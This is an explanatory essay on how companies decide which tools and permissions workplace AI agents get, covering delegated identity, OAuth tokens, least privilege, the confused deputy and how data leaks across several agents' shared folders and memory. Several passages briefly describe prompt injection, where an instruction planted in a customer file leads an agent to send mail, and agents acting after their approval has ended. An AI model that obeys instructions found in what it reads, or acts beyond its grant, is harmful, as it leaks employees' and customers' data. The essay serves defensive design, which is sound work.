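# Deciding which employees' AI agents may use which tools

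## Whose permissions does a workplace AI agent use?

A workplace AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools, usually on behalf of an employee. For example, an employee preparing for a customer meeting can have an agent search the company's files, look up the account in the sales database, and draft and send a message. Companies already had rules about who may do these things. HR staff can open the salary files, for instance, but sales staff cannot. These rules are part of access control, the area of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Because an agent acts between the employee and the file, someone has to decide whose permissions the agent uses.

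Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes actions. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in online, South (2025) uses the word only for systems that take actions the model chooses while it is running. A *tool* is any operation an agent can call, such as searching files, querying a database, sending mail or opening a web page. A *connector* is a packaged link that gives an agent tools in one outside system, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking models to tools, which South found was more widely adopted than its rivals. The first version of MCP had no authentication, so neither end could prove who it was. Its designers added authentication later, after feedback from users.

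Permissions belong to a *principal*, the person, agent or service in whose name an action is taken. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that pass work to one another, classes an agent as a principal with credentials and permissions but no intent of its own. A *trust boundary*, such as the one between HR and sales, is a line that an organisation lets data or authority cross only after a check.

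Brackwell is an invented maker of industrial pumps with 1,000 employees. Ana works in HR and handles salary and health files. Her agent can search those files and draft documents, but it cannot use the web or send email outside the company. Ben works in sales. His agent can browse the web and write to customers, but his account has no access to HR's files. Chen is an engineer who builds agents for other people. Dee is a contractor whose account has access to only one project's files. Ana and Ben share a planning folder, where they work out how many salespeople to hire next year.

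### From a sentence to an answer

Ben asks his agent to find the delivery date Brackwell promised Northgate and send Northgate's buyer an update. He has already signed in, so the agent application has a verified account to work with. The application fetches a list of tools from each connector. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry includes the tool's name and a definition of the inputs it accepts, and a connector may return a shorter list to a caller with fewer rights. Ben's list includes "Send external mail" and Ana's doesn't, which is one way Brackwell can make their agents differ.

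The application then passes Ben's sentence and the tool list to the model, which produces only text. When that text is a tool call, such as a file search for "Northgate delivery", the application forwards it. MCP lets the model choose the tool, but the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the user the inputs before sending them.

The call reaches the connector's server with a credential attached, and the specification requires that server to enforce access controls. Usually the server must then contact another system, in this case Brackwell's file store, with a second credential. South reported in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this second connection and that builders often wrote custom code for it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the parties that may take part in a single exchange: the user,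 the application, its MCP clients, the connectors' servers, the authorization servers that issue credentials, and the databases or internal services that the connectors' servers contact. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes the trust relationships among these parties more explicit, mostly by spelling out practices that older systems already followed. The most important check for Ben comes last, when the file store compares the account in the second credential with the list of accounts that may open the Northgate file.

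The file's contents go back to the model and the cycle starts again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes this cycle. The system takes in instructions, gathers context, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. It may go back for more tools and data several times before it responds. Ben's second round produces a call to the mail tool. That call goes to a different connector and is subject to a different check, which determines whether this account may write to people outside Brackwell. Ben gets his answer after the email is sent.

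Each of these checks needs its own decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that a valid permission at one trust boundary does not establish permission at the next. Access to a document does not necessarily include authority to transmit it, and sending a record to an outside service for processing is already a disclosure, even if the result comes straight back. The survey also distinguishes between having a tool available and being authorized to use it. The tool list determines what an agent can invoke, but not whether a particular call is permitted. Content the agent reads during a task does not grant authority either. A retrieved file may supply the delivery date, but a line in it that reads "copy this to the following address" does not give anyone permission to do so.

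### Tokens and scopes

The credential on each call is normally an *access token*. Before tokens, you had to give an outside application your password if it needed your calendar. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out the standard that replaced this practice. Under that standard, the application gets limited access, either on the owner's behalf or on its own. In *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2022), a draft revision from the body that writes internet standards, a token represents specific attributes of that access, such as its scope and lifetime. A *scope* names a kind of operation, such as "read calendar" or "send mail". Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so anyone who steals one can use it while it remains valid. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business,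 AWS, recommends that agents' credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes.

Scopes are coarse. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar. The user must grant access to the whole calendar interface, which lets the agent read, change or create any event. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a policy that caps payments at $500, which would still allow a $499 payment when the user asked for $100. Timing is also a weakness. According to *Bounded Agents*, the issuing system decides whether an application may act for a user on a resource at the moment it issues the token. That decision doesn't account for what the agent does afterward. Ben's token authorizes his agent to send mail but contains no record that he asked for one message to one buyer.

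### Three ways to give an agent a name

A token also has to belong to somebody, and companies have three arrangements to pick from.

Under *delegated identity*, the agent acts with the permissions of the employee using it. Ben's agent can open the files Ben can open, and if he can't open salary files, neither can his agent. Whose name appears in the file store's log depends on how the builders set up the system. In the crude version, which engineers call impersonation, the agent presents Ben's own token or password and the log shows only Ben. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* defines the better version, delegation, in which the agent represents Ben but keeps a separate identity, and the token names both. Microsoft's agent service uses delegation by exchanging the user's token for one that carries the agent's identity and the user's permissions.

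Ben is the obvious person to answer for what his agent does, since he asked for the work and the authority is his. But under impersonation, if a customer record vanishes and the log lists "Ben", an investigator cannot tell whether he or the agent deleted it. Impersonation is common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff blog post, describes people giving agents their own credentials as a pattern that spread quickly. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes part of the problem to OAuth itself, which pushes builders who use it unmodified towards either replaying the user's token or issuing fixed keys with broad access. The problem is worse with agents that click through web pages in a browser, because South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

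Delegated identity can also expose data to people who lack permission to see it, and better logs do not fix this. It works as intended when the only person who reads the agent's answer is the person whose permissions the agent uses. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer may see salaries, so the agent may too, and its answers can reveal them to channel members who could not have looked them up. In 2025 South found no popular protocol that would limit such an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the channel.

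Some tasks continue when no employee is logged in. Onboarding a new hire, for example, takes days or weeks and involves the IT department, the HR system and the benefits provider, so a token that lasts only as long as Ana's session would expire long before the end. For such jobs, a company can give the agent its own account, called an *agent identity*. Microsoft lets customers assign access rights directly to such an account and, in its developer documentation, suggests using one for scheduled tasks, monitoring, and email sent from the agent's own mailbox. The target system's log then shows the agent's name instead of an employee's.

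The account such an agent uses determines what a user can reach through it, and the user's own permissions may have no effect. Suppose Brackwell lets Dee ask the onboarding agent when a new colleague starts, and the agent can also read that colleague's health form. If the HR system receives only the agent's name, it can't treat Dee's question differently from Ana's. AWS's remedy is to send the user's identity along with the call, so that the system holding the data can apply the user's limits on top of the agent's. This doesn't help on an overnight run, which has no user, and nobody is responsible for the result unless the company has named an owner. The NIST post calls for agents to have their own identifiers, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. Booth and colleagues still list how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorization as an open question.

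The last arrangement tends to arise because it is convenient. Chen builds an agent that answers questions about pump specifications, and the quickest way to connect it to the engineering files is to sign in once, as Chen, and publish it. Everyone who uses the agent then acts through Chen's access, known as the *builder's credentials*. Dee, whose own account opens one project, can ask about every project that Chen can open. Microsoft, whose Copilot Studio product permits this by default, warns that a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. The file store logs each query under Chen's name, though Chen typed none of them and may not know they happened. This is the worst of the three arrangements for accountability because the log names the wrong person.

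People still let agents use their builder's credentials, partly out of laziness and partly because some agents have to run without a user present. When an administrator forbids builder's credentials in Copilot Studio, every tool call needs a user to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working. Giving those agents their own identity would be cleaner, but someone would have to set up, review and eventually delete another account. A single agent can also act for a user in the morning and on its own account at night, so whose permissions it uses may differ from run to run.

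South judges the existing OAuth mechanisms adequate for a request like Ben's, which comes from one user inside one company. Official guidance on the harder cases is still to come. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published the concept paper in February 2026 and has since released a summary of the comments it received, but the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as soliciting comments. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the centre's newer term for AI.

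Suppose Brackwell sets up delegated identity correctly for Ana's and Ben's agents. Each token names the employee and the agent, and neither agent can open a file that its user cannot. Brackwell also fits each agent's tools to its job, following least privilege, the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Ana's agent reads health files, so it gets no web access or external mail. Ben's agent cannot read health files, so it gets both. But Ana, Ben and their agents can all read and write in the planning folder. Ana's agent could therefore copy health data into that folder, and Ben's agent could read it there and send it outside the company.

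## What does the doctrine of least privilege ask for, and where do agents strain it?

Brackwell withheld web access from Ana's agent because it reads health files and can do its work without the web. The same reasoning appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes how a computer shared by many people could give each of them different powers. In one of its examples, an airline's booking clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a gate clerk can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to keep the list from the booking clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right manager.

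Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They meant these as warnings, so a design may break one, but someone should then check that doing so causes no harm. Four of the eight bear directly on what an agent may do.

### Four principles for shared computers

*Least privilege* covered programs as well as people from the start. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that each should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle also shortens investigations. If customer records leak at Brackwell and only four agents could read them, the security team has four agents to examine.

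*Fail-safe defaults* mean that access stays off until someone grants it. This is safer because people are more likely to notice missing access than excess access. If Brackwell forgets to give Ben's agent the customer database, Ben finds out that morning and asks for it. If Brackwell instead allows every tool except those on a forbidden list and forgets to list one, the mistake can last for years, because nobody complains about a tool that works. This matters with connectors because a supplier can add a tool in an update. With fail-safe defaults, the new tool stays off until someone at Brackwell turns it on.

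Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the person's authority may have changed since then. An access token is one such stored result. If Brackwell removes Ben's mail rights at ten past nine, a token he got at nine may keep working until it expires. This is a good reason to follow AWS's advice that agents' credentials expire within the hour.

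*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys to unlock something, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the box. An *approval gate* applies the same idea to agents by making them wait for a person to permit an action.

### The confused deputy

A program can hold only the privileges it needs and still misuse them. The standard example is a story Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Hardy, who worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, called the story nearly true and said it happened about eleven years earlier.

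Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Tymshare's engineers also had it write statistics on which language features people used to a file called STAT in the same directory, so they gave it permission to write any file there. Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.

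One customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write to that directory, so the operating system let it open the file. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when someone added the licence. The obvious repairs failed because refusing every file in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, while refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

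Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It needed the licence to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which one it was using. A *confused deputy* is a program that uses authority granted by one party to serve another party who lacks it. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and permit its use. The customer would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a customer without a ticket for BILL could not send output there.

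Chen's agent for pump specifications has the same flaw as the Tymshare compiler, which was misused through just a file name. The agent answers Dee's question with Chen's authority. Delegated identity removes this problem, but an agent can also take direction from what it reads. If an outsider plants an instruction to send mail in a customer file and Ben's agent follows it, the outsider uses Ben's right to send mail.

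### Roles, attributes and divided duties

Brackwell has 1,000 employees and can't maintain a separate list of permissions for each. The usual solution is a *role*, a named set of permissions given to everyone who does a certain job or task. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) gave an early formal account in *Role-Based Access Controls*. At the time, commercial systems commonly let users pass on access to files they controlled, but Ferraiolo and Kuhn pointed out that in many organisations the information belongs to the organisation, not to the employee who works with it. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe medicine but can't hand that power to a nurse.

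Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model has three rules. A user needs an active role to do anything beyond logging in. The organization must have authorized the user for that role. Each transaction the user executes must be on the role's list. In their notation, if subject *s* can execute transaction *t*, then *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)), the set of transactions authorized for the active role of *s*. The implication runs in one direction only, so a transaction on the list can still be off limits to a particular person. Their example is a trainee who holds the supervisor role with extra restrictions. A company can treat an agent the same way and give it fewer permissions than its user's role allows.

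*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes sessions in which a person with several roles activates only the ones needed for the current work. Ben could leave a refunds role off while he writes quotes. But in the basic model the choice is his, and he may find it easier to leave every role on. Sandhu and colleagues also warn that a security officer can set up roles that violate least privilege. They mention that a "user" could include intelligent autonomous agents such as robots, but limit the term to human beings for simplicity.

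*Attribute-based access control* decides access using facts about the person, the data and the circumstances. Brackwell might let an employee open a customer record if the employee works in sales and the record belongs to the employee's region. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined such rules, including one that would open a file only on weekdays between nine and four. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards, now includes the approach. NIST describes attributes as properties that a system attaches to data and to active parties, including processes that act for people. With these rules, Brackwell doesn't have to create a role for every combination of job and region, but the rules depend on accurate facts, since a record that lists the wrong region would be open to the wrong salespeople.

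Some operations are dangerous only in combination, such as starting a payment and authorizing it. *Separation of duty* prevents one person from performing all of them. In the static version, nobody may hold both roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this could be too rigid for a business, so they also described a dynamic version in which someone may hold both roles but may not authorize a payment they started. The system must then check who the user is as well as their role.

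Agents can undermine that check. Suppose Ben enters a refund from his own account and asks a finance agent with its own account to approve it. The payment system records two names and lets the refund through, although Ben initiated both steps. To enforce the rule, Brackwell has to send the payment system Ben's identity along with the agent's.

### The wording of AC-6

Least privilege is control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue. Under it, an organisation should allow "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the authorized access that assigned tasks require. Ben's agent is such a process, so the control already covers it.

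A supplementary control, AC-6(8), addresses a problem close to Hardy's. It requires organisations to prevent software they specify from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. NIST explains that such software may indirectly give people more privileges than the organisation assigned them, as Chen's agent does for Dee. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the US government's security requirements for cloud services, applies the control to any software except what is "explicitly documented". An agent that runs on its builder's wider access would therefore need a documented exception.

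AC-6 has no version for agents yet. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue for single-agent and multi-agent systems, but in October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases.

### Working out what Ben's agent may do

An agent's *capability ceiling* is the largest set of tools that the company will ever let it have for a certain user or role. Its *effective authority* in a given run includes only the operations that are within the user's rights (U), within the ceiling (C) and needed for the task (T), written U ∩ C ∩ T.

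The rule combines limits already in the literature. Sandhu and colleagues noted that when role-based control operates alongside other kinds of access control, a request must satisfy all of them. Zhou and Zhang define a grant to an agent as part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends two limits that correspond to the task and the ceiling. For the task, an agent that has to calculate a total and then email it should hold only the calculator during the first step and get the mail tool later. For the ceiling, a role limits the kinds of action the agent may ever take.

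Ben asks his agent to draft a renewal quote for Northgate. He has the right to read customer records, read the planning folder, email people outside Brackwell and issue refunds. Brackwell's ceiling for sales agents excludes refunds. The task requires reading customer records and writing a draft. The table lists writing a message and sending it separately because Ben's right to email people outside Brackwell covers both.

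| Operation | Ben's rights | Agent's ceiling | Needed for the draft | Allowed in this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the planning folder | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Draft mail to a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail outside | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Issue refunds | Yes | No | No | No |

The ceiling matters even though a quote doesn't need a refund, because the task's needs are the least certain of the three sets. Someone or something has to infer them from Ben's sentence. If an email in Northgate's file leads the software to treat a refund as part of the renewal, refunds enter T, but the agent still can't issue one because refunds are outside C. The user's rights prevent a different mistake. If Dee uses the same agent, it can't read customer records for her, because her own account can't open them.

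An overnight run has no user, so only the ceiling and the task restrict it. Brackwell should therefore set a lower ceiling for an agent that runs alone than for one that works while Ben is at his desk.

Even a correct overlap can get lost before it reaches the tool, since a token with a coarse scope such as "send mail" drops any limit on the recipient or the content. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the controls allow only what the approved policy allows. Brackwell can meet this condition by having the mail service check the recipient, or by checking the message before it reaches the service.

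### Where agents strain the doctrine

Applying the overlap rule requires knowing what the task needs. Zhou and Zhang identify three difficulties that agents create for access control, and the most basic is that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Ben's agent may discover partway through the task that it needs the contracts folder, because Northgate's price depends on a discount in an old contract. Granting every folder that might prove useful would mostly defeat least privilege, but if Brackwell granted only the customer record, the agent would have to stop and ask.

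The choice of plan also changes which permissions the agent needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. An agent can process approved records locally, or fetch a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. The outside-service plan may need every permission it includes, so a reviewer who sees only that plan would find nothing to cut. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses a plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fit within the current grant G (A(π) ⊆ G).

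When no such plan is apparent, they suggest working in stages. The user authorizes limited exploration, and the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing permissions. It asks the user separately for any more access. This seems right for Ben's quote, where the agent could learn from the customer record that a discount exists and then ask for one contract. The company still has to decide how much exploration is safe, and even a look around HR files can expose something private.

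The next difficulty is that an agent has to use what it reads, even though the text grants no authority. If Northgate's file names a new buyer, Ben's agent should probably address the quote to that person. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using information to settle a choice the user has already allowed and using it to widen the permission, which requires approval from someone with the authority to give it.

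Restricting the form of the text doesn't solve this. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, yet it determines whether confidential data leaves the company. The source therefore needs the right to give that answer, which a manager may have but a comment in the draft doesn't.

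Work can also continue after the approval for it has ended. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in which an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may expose sensitive data, and cutting them off may disrupt the work. Agents create more ways for this to happen. An agent may pass part of a job to another agent, which keeps going after the first has changed its plan. It may also keep a copy of a file after losing access to the original. If Ben moves to another department on Friday, a quote his agent queued for Monday may still go out. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing a credential doesn't by itself cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and can't recall information that someone has received.

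Limits on quantity can fail in a similar way. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user ends up with two items. A retry can also lead to two purchases if the original order went through but the confirmation never arrived. Conventional software gives each operation an identifier so that the shop can recognize a repeat. But an agent may respond to the missing confirmation by changing the order, splitting it or trying a different tool, and the new attempt no longer matches the old identifier.

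The overlap rule is also weak because employees usually have more access than their jobs need, a problem that predates agents. The 1995 NIST bulletin *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* explained that people in a job category may get more privileges than they need because tailoring access is difficult. It presented roles as the remedy, but a role has to suit everyone who holds it, and jobs change. NIST's catalogue therefore includes regular reviews of whether people still need their privileges. Between reviews, a salesperson who used to work in customer support can keep the old access for years, since employees seldom report having too much.

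This surplus matters more once an agent can use it. Ben may never open most of the folders he can access, because he doesn't know they exist or has no reason to look. An agent with a search tool can search all of them to answer one question. If Brackwell copies Ben's rights to his agent, it also copies every permission that someone forgot to remove.

### Is an agent just another program?

A security manager could object that none of this requires a new doctrine. An agent is software that a user runs, and companies have controlled software for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder applied least privilege to every program, and AC-6 covers processes that act for users. They used the term *confinement* for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. Ordinary programs could also misuse their authority because of something a stranger typed, as Hardy's compiler did.

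The objection is right about the principles but weaker on the methods companies use to apply them, because some of those methods depend on knowing in advance what a program will do. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's bank example, a teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. They differ in the procedures they run, so the bank controls who may run each one. This works because designers decide beforehand what each procedure does with which data, and someone can certify the result. An agent with the same file access, however, puts together its own procedure while it runs.

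Zhou and Zhang draw a similar contrast with conventional distributed systems, where code determines which component calls which, and the logic that controls the program is separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its next call from ordinary language that mixes instructions with whatever it has read. Real programs were never quite this orderly, as Tymshare discovered, but the difference is still large enough to affect which permissions a company can safely grant.

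Suppose Brackwell's payroll program can read every salary. Its engineers can accept that because they have read the code and know it only prints payslips. The code limits the program further than its permissions do. An agent with the same access has no comparable code to inspect, so Brackwell has to rely more on permissions to limit it. Ben, like his agent, decides his own next step, but Brackwell interviewed and trained him, and he knows he could lose his job. Brackwell has no equivalent safeguards for his agent. It can keep the old principles, but it has to apply them to each run instead of relying on a role it set up once for a whole job.

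The overlap rule also applies to only one agent's permissions at a time. It keeps Ben's agent out of the planning folder while the agent drafts a quote. But if Ben asks it to summarise next year's hiring plan for an outside recruiter, the task needs both the folder and external mail. Both are within his rights and the agent's ceiling, so the run can go ahead with access to external mail and whatever Ana's agent has left in the folder. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's separate principle of *least common mechanism*, designers should minimise what users share, because anything shared can carry information between them. Saltzer and Schroeder also described rules that would still apply to data after someone had read it, which they called putting "strings on information", but in 1975 they found such systems rare and incomplete.

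## Why can a colleague's agent expose data that your own agent is kept from leaking?

Data can leave a company in several steps, each taken by a different agent. Ana's agent has no *outbound channel* (any tool that can carry data to people not cleared for it, such as external mail, web requests or public posting). Other agents have one, and they can send out what hers has written down.

Suppose Ana asks her agent whether next year's budget would cover three more salespeople. The agent reads the salary files and saves a note in the planning folder that lists Lena's salary of $84,000 as one of its assumptions. Before Monday's meeting, an agent that Chen built reads the folder and writes a summary for everyone invited. A salesperson at the meeting has an agent save the summary to the sales team's shared *memory*, which holds notes from past tasks that the application gives the model in later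 ones. Two weeks later, Ben asks his agent to tell an outside recruiter roughly what Brackwell pays its salespeople. The agent finds Lena's salary in the memory and puts it in the email.

Nobody attacked Brackwell, and no agent exceeded its permissions. Ben still can't open the salary files, and neither can his agent.

### Drawing the routes

A directed graph, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows, shows why the restriction on Ana's agent failed. Every store of data, every agent and every outbound channel gets a point. An arrow runs from a store to each agent that can read it, and from an agent to each store it can write to and each channel it can use. A piece of data can get out if any path along the arrows leads from a store that holds it to an outbound channel. Lena's salary took this path:

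salary files → Ana's agent → planning folder → Chen's agent → meeting summary → a colleague's agent → shared memory → Ben's agent → external mail

Brackwell restricted Ana's agent by removing the arrows from it to the web and to external mail, but neither arrow is on this path.

Ben's agent can also take a shorter path by reading the planning folder directly, so switching off the shared memory would not have kept the salary inside. Brackwell needs to remove enough arrows to break every path. This can be simple near the source. If Ana's agent can't write to shared stores once it has read the salary files, every route through her agent closes. Near the exits, Brackwell would have to restrict every agent that might receive the data, including any that Chen builds next month. Brackwell also needs to act quickly, because the data can spread from each copy. If Ana deletes her note after the meeting,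 the summary and the memory entry remain.

Some paths by which data can leave an agent are easy to miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports on interim advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in August 2026. The NCSC tells organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants and signed-in sessions when assessing how much damage an agent could do. If Ben's agent can use a browser in which Ben is signed in to a public forum, it can post data there even though no connector lists the forum. The NCSC also recommends denying network connections by default where possible, which blocks paths that nobody has identified.

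### The arithmetic of forty readers

Suppose *n* people can open a file, and a share *p* of employees have agents with an outbound channel. The chance that one reader's agent lacks such a channel is 1 − *p*. If the readers are independent of one another, the chance that all their agents lack one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one has it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who can open the file | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
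|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

With forty readers and *p* at 5%, ensuring that one reader's agent has no outbound channel lowers the chance from 87.1% to 86.5%. Brackwell would have to cut *p* to about 0.26%, or two agents in a company of 1,000, to get the chance below 10% by restricting tools alone. It could reach the same target with *p* still at 5% by letting only two people open the file. For widely shared files, limiting the readers does far more than restricting a few agents.

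The independence assumption is unrealistic because companies assign tools by job. The chance is zero if all forty readers work in HR and no HR agent has an outbound channel, but close to 100% if they all work in sales. If either all forty agents have a channel or none do, the chance at *p* = 5% is just 5%. For a file that already exists, Brackwell can skip the formula and count the readers whose agents have outbound channels.

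The 87% is also only the chance that a route exists, and Brackwell can't tell from it how often data will travel along that route, if ever. On the other hand, the formula covers only people who can open the original file, so it misses longer routes like the one through the meeting summary.

### Deciding which connections to review

In a company of 1,000 people, shared folders connect almost everyone, through more paths than anyone could check. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to pick out the connections that deserve attention. Least privilege limits what each agent can access, while *least autonomy* also limits what an agent can reach when its permissions combine with those of other agents.

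Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments below it. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2*D* + 1) times a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. At Brackwell, a salary file and a customer record share only the company as a whole (depth 0), so their distance before the sensitivity factor is 1/2. Two files in different HR teams share a department at depth 1, so their distance before the factor is 1/8. With a factor of 1.75 for sensitive data, the distances are 0.875 and about 0.219.

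Two agents "meet" when one can write to something the other can read. Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold the company chose, the graph gets an arrow from the first agent to the second. Ana's agent can write HR documents and Ben's can read customer records, so with a threshold of 0.5 the planning folder would produce an arrow from her agent to his. Agents that can message each other also meet, and Parisel treats that link as two-way because even a reply to a delegated task can carry instructions back.

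An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Ana's agent has no mail tool, but its effective autonomy includes sending external mail because it can reach Ben's agent. The definition deliberately assumes the worst case, and it doesn't mean that Ana's agent can order Ben's to send anything.

A company satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has approved every arrow, and no two agents form a dangerous combination. Parisel calls such a combination "collusion", though it needs no intent. One kind arises when a chain of arrows connects areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as HR and outside sales. Another arises when one agent can influence another's approval decision. In a worked example with ten agents, one agent requests the release of a file and also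 writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding. Both agents are at about 0.219, well within the individual limit of 0.5, so someone who reviewed them one at a time would pass them, but the pair fails because the requester can influence the decision.

A path that the method flags for review may not be a leak. Each arrow along it can rest on a different shared file, so it's possible that no single piece of data can travel the whole way. The model ignores timing, and Parisel illustrates it with an invented company, so its false alarm rate in a real one is unknown. The threshold can also hide real problems. Two HR agents that share a folder would score at most 0.25, even with the highest sensitivity factor, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss a health record that passes between them.

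### Rules that follow the data

Approving a connection between agents doesn't settle which data may pass through it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates why file permissions can't settle it either. In its example, Tom lets Dick read a file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick copies the contents into a new file, and because he created that file, he can let Harry read it. Tom's permissions apply only to the original, so they can't prevent this.

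*Information-flow control* limits where data, and anything derived from it, may go after someone has read it. In computer scientist Dorothy Denning's formal version, a policy has a set of labels, a relation that lists which label may flow to which, and an operator that gives combined data its label. A document that draws on salary data and medical data gets both labels and may go only where both kinds of data may go. Companies rarely know exactly what a program does with what it reads, so Sandhu recommends assuming that anything it reads may end up in anything it writes. That assumption suits agents well because they decide what to write as they go.

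The **Bell–LaPadula** model, from the 1970s, protects secrets by forbidding programs to write to a level less sensitive than their own. If λ(*x*) is the sensitivity label of *x*, a program *s* may read an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*), and may write to it only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

Suppose Brackwell uses three labels, public, internal and HR, in rising order of sensitivity. Ana's agent needs the HR label to read salaries. The planning folder is only internal, so the agent can't write there and can't use it to pass Lena's salary to another agent. If Ana wants an agent to edit the folder, she has to start a separate run with the internal label, which can't open salary files. She may type in a budget total herself, because people are trusted not to leak and the model's writing rule applies only to programs.

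The same rule would stop Ben's agent from doing its job. Customer records are internal and an email to a customer goes outside, so the agent couldn't send Northgate an update about its own order. Sandhu notes that designers usually handle such cases as exceptions, for example by letting data move down only through a process that removes the sensitive parts. Brackwell could use an approval gate for customer mail, but its protection would then depend on the quality of the approvals. The rule also doesn't separate people who share a label. If everything in HR has the same label, a payroll clerk's agent can read Lena's health form.

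Some conflicts of interest depend on what a person has already seen. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash modelled the rules for financial analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst can at first open any client's files. After reading one oil company's files, the analyst can't open a rival oil company's but can still open a bank's.

If Northgate competes with another of Brackwell's customers, an agent that has read Northgate's negotiated prices shouldn't open the other customer's file. Brewer and Nash apply this limit to the person, because otherwise an analyst could read both files by using two programs. A limit on the person would be too strict for Ben, who sells to both companies. Brackwell could instead apply the limit to each run of his agent, so that Ben can know both companies' prices but no single run can mix them up in an email.

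Brewer and Nash also describe a leak like the one from Ana to Ben. User A can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and User B can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If User A copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, User B can read a competitor's secrets. They would let people write to one company's files only if they can't read identifiable information about any other company. At Brackwell, this rule would stop Ana's agent from writing to the planning folder while it can read salary files, even if it hasn't opened any.

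They make an exception for information anonymized well enough to hide whom it concerns. Ana's agent could therefore put the sales department's total pay in the planning folder. The total hides individual salaries only if it covers enough people. In a team of two, each person could subtract their own salary from the total and learn the other's.

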